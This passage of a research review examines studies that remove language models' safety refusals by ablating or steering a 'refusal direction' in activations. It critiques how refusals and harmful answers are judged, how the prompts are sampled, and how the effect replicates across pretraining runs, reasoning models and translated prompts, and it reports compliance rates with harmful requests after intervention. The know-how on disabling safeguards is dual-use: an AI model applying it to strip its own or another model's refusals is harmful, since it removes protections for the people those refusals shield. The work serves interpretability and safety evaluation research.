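Researchers can account for similar prompts by bootstrapping over groups, which means repeatedly drawing whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculating the score each time. Drawing individual prompts treats near-copies as separate evidence. Chang and colleagues calculated many of their intervals by drawing individual prompts. Their data included 1,212 jailbreak prompts that combined just 300 harmful requests with 91 templates, so each request appeared about four times and each template about 13 times. Those intervals may be somewhat too narrow for predicting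 results on new requests or templates. For some of their main results, the team also calculated intervals by drawing whole groups of models trained on the same data, but that measures a different source of uncertainty.

If one topic supplies half of the test prompts, it determines half of the score, even with a wider interval. To correct this, researchers need to average within each group before averaging across groups.

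### How well do judges detect refusals?

Phrase matching takes the least compute of any method for judging refusals, and both Arditi and colleagues and Vu and Nguyen used it for their refusal scores. Joad and colleagues compared it with the WildGuard classifier on responses to XSTest's 450 prompts. Three of the researchers labelled each response as a refusal or not, and all three agreed on 401 responses. On those, phrase matching agreed with the human labels 90.0% of the time and WildGuard 96.3%.

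These figures exclude the hardest cases, the 49 responses on which the three annotators disagreed. WildGuard's labels matched the majority's on 89.5% of all 450 responses, which implies that they matched on only about 17 of those 49. In the examples Joad and colleagues give, the model asks for clarification, mentions a limitation before giving some help, or corrects the premise of the question. WildGuard classified all of these as refusals. But pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 89.7% to 95.3% of responses, so no judge could match all three annotators on every response.

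The 90% figure for phrase matching and the 56% that Chao and colleagues found come from different tests. Joad and colleagues asked whether a response was a refusal, while Chao and colleagues asked whether a jailbreak had succeeded. The 300 examples that Chao and colleagues used included 100 harmless ones from XSTest. An ordinary answer to a harmless question contains no refusal phrase, so phrase matching would wrongly count it as a successful jailbreak. Those examples could account for up to 33 of the 44 percentage points of disagreement. Phrase matching therefore detects ordinary refusals fairly well but detects harmful answers poorly.

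WildGuard can also make the opposite mistake and miss refusals. In the models that Chang and colleagues trained, it labeled an average of 52.8% of responses to jailbreak prompts as non-refusals. After auditing its labels, the researchers lowered that estimate to 27.8%, so nearly half of the apparent non-refusals were probably refusals. This shows that a judge with 96% agreement on one kind of prompt can be badly wrong on another, though the correction doesn't apply directly to ablation tests, which generally use plain requests without jailbreaks.

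Ablation may also change how a model phrases its refusals. If the model stops saying "I'm sorry" but still declines in other words, phrase matching will overstate the effect. This particularly concerns the original study, because Arditi and colleagues chose each direction partly by how much ablating it reduced the probability of a typical refusal opening. A refusal score based on stock phrases partly measures the same change, so their separate safety score is better evidence. The most direct check would be to have people label a sample of responses from before and after ablation without knowing which are which. Joad and colleagues report checking steered responses by hand, but the agreement figures in their appendix come from a test that involved no ablation.

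Judge errors can also inflate a result when researchers test only prompts that the model refused before ablation, as Joad and colleagues did. The refusal rate on those prompts starts at 100%, so it can only fall. If WildGuard mistook a clarifying question for a refusal before ablation, a slightly different question afterwards might count as a success even though the model's behaviour had hardly changed. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop in safety refusals is unsurprising because of how they selected the prompts. Ablating a random direction on the same prompts would show how many refusals disappear because of small disruptions and labelling errors.

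### Not refusing and giving a harmful answer

A response can avoid refusing without giving the user anything harmful. Vu and Nguyen therefore had a reasoning model sort responses into four types:

- **Direct:** the model answers the request.
- **Indirect:** it seems unwilling at first but then answers.
- **Redirect:** it neither agrees nor refuses, and offers something harmless instead.
- **Refusal:** it explicitly declines.

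In five of the six models, as the angle moved away from the one that produced the most refusals, redirections became common before direct or indirect answers did. A measure that counts only refusals would therefore make the intervention appear to work before the models began to answer harmful requests. Phrase matching can also make the opposite error, counting an indirect answer as a refusal because it opens with a stock apology, even though it contains the harmful material.

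An incoherent response can also count as a success. When Vu and Nguyen rotated every activation, including those that did not point towards refusal, two models with 3 billion parameters often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles. The prompts were in English, but refusal phrases appeared in various languages for Llama 3.2 3B and mostly in Chinese for Qwen 2.5 3B. A list of English refusal phrases would miss the ones in other languages.

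An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Suppose an ablated model responds to 100 harmful requests with 50 harmful answers, 20 harmless redirections, 20 incoherent responses and 10 refusals. Four of the refusals use wording that isn't on the phrase list, and no other response contains a listed phrase.

| What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase | 94% |
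| Not a refusal, according to a perfect judge | 90% |
| Not a refusal, leaving out incoherent responses | 88% |
| A harmful answer | 50% |

All four figures are correct, but they measure different things. The third is the most relevant to whether a direction is necessary for refusal, because a harmless redirection is not an explicit refusal and incoherent text provides little evidence about refusal. Researchers who use it should also report how many responses they left out, since an intervention that makes most responses incoherent could still score well on the rest. To find out whether a model has lost its safeguards, they need the share of harmful answers.

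The original study's second test gives some idea of the gap in practice. Arditi and colleagues used HarmBench's own classifier to count harmful answers to the 159 HarmBench prompts. With the direction removed and no system prompt, six Llama 2 and Qwen models gave harmful answers to only 61% to 80% of them. The other responses could include refusals, harmless redirections and poor answers, so the result doesn't show how many refusals were left.

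Even that measure depends on the judge. In the comparison by Chao and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier agreed with human experts on 78.3% of responses and wrongly flagged 26.8% of those the experts considered safe. Many of these false alarms were on the harmless XSTest examples, so the error rate may be lower on responses to harmful requests. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B each agreed with the experts more than 90% of the time. The other 200 of the 300 responses came from jailbreaks of AdvBench requests, and near-copies among those requests may make the agreement figures less certain than the sample size suggests.

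Researchers also need to measure coherence separately, and no single measure is reliable. Vu and Nguyen used perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict. They scored each response with the unsteered model. For Qwen 2.5 3B, perplexity was well above normal at more than half of the angles, which fits the incoherent text they saw. For Llama 3.2 3B, it stayed closer to normal. They attribute this to the model still refusing, but in other languages. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee a sensible answer, because a phrase repeated many times becomes easy to predict. Chang and colleagues instead used fixed rules to exclude responses that repeated themselves or echoed the prompt, but such rules would miss fluent text unrelated to the request. Arditi and colleagues used several measures of coherence and considered each flawed.

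## Does the result hold in other models and languages when the prompts stay the same?

When ablation leaves many refusals in place, the cause may be the extraction prompts or the model itself. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the same prompts and changing the model or language. If the prompts give an effective direction in one model but not in another, narrow prompts can't fully explain the failure. They may still contribute, since they might work better in some models than in others.

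As with the original study's 13 models, success across many models can't rule out a flaw in the prompts they share. Chang and colleagues found such a flaw when they computed a harm direction at the last token of each instruction, in models from 75 separate pretraining runs (pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from general text). In 71 of the 75, the token that ended the instruction explained 97% to 99% of the variation along this direction. A likely cause is that 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, against 19% of the harmless ones. The number of replications alone would have made this direction seem very well established.

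The refusal direction had the same problem to a lesser degree. The last token of the instruction explained 19% to 57% of the direction's variation where it best matched differences in refusal between models. Correcting for that token barely changed the match, so the way prompts end does not explain the direction's link to refusal.

### Twelve models from one recipe

For their main ablation test, Chang and colleagues used three models with a billion parameters each, pretrained on the same data with different random seeds. The seed sets a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. They then gave four copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced twelve models.

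They computed each model's direction from 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, twice as many as in the original study, after removing the overlaps with the test prompts.

The team had decided in advance that ablation should at least double the share of plain harmful requests that a model failed to refuse. All twelve models passed easily, with increases of 2.8 to 4.3 times. But a ratio is a poor measure here, because a model that starts at 30% can't even reach 3.4 times that rate. It is more useful to ask what share of the original refusals disappeared:

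(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

By this measure, ablation ended 72% to 97% of refusals. The table shows the percentage of requests the models did not refuse, as a range across the four models from each pretraining run.

| Pretraining run | Before ablation | After, best location for each model | After, one location for all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 95–97 | 43–51 |
| 2 | 28–30 | 80–98 | 92–95 |
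| 3 | 27–28 | 88–98 | 90–95 |

For the last column, the team took every direction from the same location (layer and token position). Ablation ended only 25% to 34% of refusals in the four models from run 1, and two of them missed the doubling standard. All three runs used the same prompts, pretraining data and safety training, so the difference between runs comes from chance events in pretraining. A researcher who had only a model from run 1, and looked only at that location, could easily have blamed AdvBench or concluded that refusal needs several directions.

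However, in all four models from run 1 and one from run 2, no candidate direction met the original study's limit on side effects, so the team dropped that limit. The chosen directions ended refusals in these models, but they may also have changed other behaviour more than the original study allowed.

Directions from different runs were nearly perpendicular, as we would expect when each run has its own coordinates. To compare them, the team rotated one run's activation space to line up with another's, using separate instructions. On average, ablating the rotated direction had 90% of the effect of ablating the model's own direction. Without the rotation, the effect was close to zero. The three runs therefore seem to have learned similar arrangements, although the alignment for run 1 depended heavily on the formatting tokens, which are identical in every prompt.

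One direction still did not explain everything about these models' refusals. Models from different runs refuse somewhat different jailbreak prompts. For each prompt, the team set one model's component along the refusal direction to the value from a model of another run. Models from different runs respond less similarly than models from the same run, and this change closed about 49% of that gap. Using values from the wrong prompts made the models less alike. The rest of the gap could involve other directions, or the same direction at other locations, since the team changed it at only one.

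### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before giving a final answer. They can settle on refusing during the chain of thought, after the formatting tokens that researchers usually use to compute a refusal direction.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They drew 100 harmful prompts from the same four collections as the original study and 100 benign ones from Alpaca. They tested the direction computed from these prompts on 100 JailbreakBench requests that the model normally refuses. They subtracted the direction, rather than ablating it, to steer the model away from refusal, and they varied how they treated the model's written reasoning.

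| Steering away from refusal | Written reasoning | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew during steering | 94% |
| No | Taken from a steered run | 48% |

The three steered rows use the same extraction prompts and test requests, so narrow prompts can't explain why the rate ranges from 39% to 94%. When the team held the original reasoning fixed, the model's context still contained text it had written on the way to a refusal, and steering had to overcome that text as well as the activations. Some requests needed both steering and the changed reasoning. Steering alone produced 39 answers and the changed reasoning alone produced 48, which would cover at most 87 requests even with no overlap, while the two together produced 94 answers.

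Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal in this model depends jointly on activations and written reasoning. That seems right, but it weakens the original claim less than it seems to. In an ordinary steering experiment, the model writes everything under steering, which corresponds to the row with 94%. One direction was enough there because steering also changed the reasoning.

The 70% is harder to interpret because the team lists no unsteered run with the reasoning removed, so some of those requests might have been answered without steering. The team also checked its judges on 50 responses. Phrase matching caught only 36% of this model's refusals, while a Llama Guard classifier caught 84%, so the original study's refusal score would have been badly misleading here.

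*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* provides evidence from four models that the prompt alone often doesn't determine whether a model refuses. For each prompt, the researchers generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain, then scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. In the same DeepSeek model, the average standard deviation of the scores was 0.21 across all answers to a prompt but 0.11 among answers that followed the same chain. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model trained to reason about safety rules, the corresponding figures were 0.045 and 0.003. A direction measured before the reasoning begins can't fully capture a decision that depends on what the model writes next.

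The researchers also tested ablation with a broader set of 1,946 prompts, about a quarter of them from AdvBench and the rest from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, StrongREJECT and OR-Bench, a collection of borderline requests. They contrasted prompts that a model consistently refused with prompts from the same pool that it consistently answered, instead of using the usual contrast between AdvBench and Alpaca.

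On 487 held-out prompts, the four models refused between 30% and 93% before ablation and at most about 10% afterwards. On the 24 prompts that all four models had always refused, the results were much more mixed, with average compliance scores ranging from 0.29 to 0.89. The two results are compatible if the remaining refusals are concentrated among the most clearly harmful requests, but 24 prompts are too few to be confident about this.

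Ablation also did more damage than in the original study. Scores on reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their starting value, and ablating one of the two directions tried in GPT-OSS-20B raised the model's share of unfinished responses from 2% to 40%. We can't attribute the greater damage to the models' reasoning alone, because the researchers changed both the models and the prompts. But using varied prompts did not prevent the damage.

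### Directions from translated prompts

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate the original study's prompts into 13 languages, including German, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba. They computed each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts in a single language.

Ablating the English direction raised compliance with harmful requests in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well as the English one, with compliance near or above 90% in nearly all target languages across a Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen model. But the Yoruba direction transferred poorly to most other languages. The models complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba before any intervention.

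The test set had 572 prompts, which is the combined size of JailbreakBench (100), StrongREJECT (313) and the 159 HarmBench prompts from the original study's second test. If the prompts came from those three sources, leakage from the extraction set is probably small.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with.

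| Source of the ablated direction | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language, including their own. This is too strong for Tajik, because ablating its direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, ending 63% of the refusals there. The Bashkir direction did much worse, and ablating it made the model refuse more often in Bashkir.

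The English direction ended 81% of the few refusals in Bashkir and 89% of those in Tajik. Refusals in these languages therefore depend on a direction that can be found with the English prompts but mostly not with the translated ones. The most likely reason is that the model rarely refuses in these languages, and comparing harmful with harmless requests reveals little about refusal if the model answers both. Dropping the harmful prompts that a model is likely to answer, as Wang and colleagues did, helps only if enough refused prompts remain.

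Weak refusal of this kind occurs in more than one model. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four open models on 100 prompts in both English and Somali. The models refused 83% to 100% of the prompts in English but only 5% to 60% in Somali.

Ivanova's result has two other possible explanations. Some prompts may have lost their meaning in machine translation. She checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident in the Bashkir ones. The choice of layer may also matter, because the Bashkir and English directions were almost perpendicular at the layer used for English but most similar at later layers.

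### Are translations independent evidence?

Translation changes the words, the grammar and often the script. A direction that depended on particular English words such as "steal" would be unlikely to work on Thai requests, unless the model represents the Thai equivalent in the same way. Successful transfer is therefore good evidence against the most superficial explanations.

Replicating the result with translated prompts is poor evidence against the other explanations, because a translated collection keeps the original's topics and near-duplicates. AdvBench's 24 requests for bomb-making instructions have the same weight in the average when they are translated into Korean. The triggering cues keep their alarming meaning, the harmless prompts still concern everyday tasks, and harm still coincides with refusal wherever the model refuses. Wang and colleagues translated their test prompts back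 into English and compared them with the originals. Similarity scores ranged from 72 out of 100 for Yoruba to 91 for Dutch, so most of the meaning survived.

The earlier formula for effective sample size shows how little translation adds. Suppose researchers used the same 128 harmful requests in all 14 languages, which gives 1,792 prompts in clusters of 14. With a within-cluster correlation of 0.8, these are worth

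1,792 / (1 + 13 × 0.8) ≈ 157

independent prompts. Wang and colleagues drew a separate random sample for each language, but from translations of one shared pool, so the samples could not include any request that the English pool lacked. Their 14 languages are much better evidence about how models handle language than about the variety of harmful requests.

### Failures that narrow prompts cannot explain

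In the clearest cases, the same prompts succeed under one condition and fail under another. This happened when researchers steered the DeepSeek model and changed only how they treated its reasoning. Similarly, the default system prompt weakened ablation in the original study's Llama 2 models. In both cases, text that the model reads alongside the request can keep it refusing even after researchers have intervened on the direction.

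The location a direction is taken from explains other failures. Ablation had a weak effect in Chang and colleagues' first pretraining run, but the same models lost nearly all their refusals when the team took the direction from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also found that location mattered in Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating their chosen direction cut refusals from 99% to 2%, but ablating differences in means from two other locations left refusal rates of 100% and 55%. Location may also explain why the XSTest direction in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* worked in Qwen 7B but not in Gemma.

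The failures in Bashkir and Yoruba are different because they are partly due to the prompts. The researchers needed requests that the model refuses in those languages. A wider range of topics would probably not have helped, since the same requests worked in English.

In most of these failures, a single direction worked once the researchers changed the location, the source language or the treatment of the reasoning, so the failures don't show that refusal requires several directions. They are evidence against the stronger claim that a direction computed once from a standard set of prompts will control refusal wherever and however researchers apply it. These studies also can't show whether one direction controls refusals unrelated to harm, because nearly all their extraction prompts contrast harmful requests with harmless ones.
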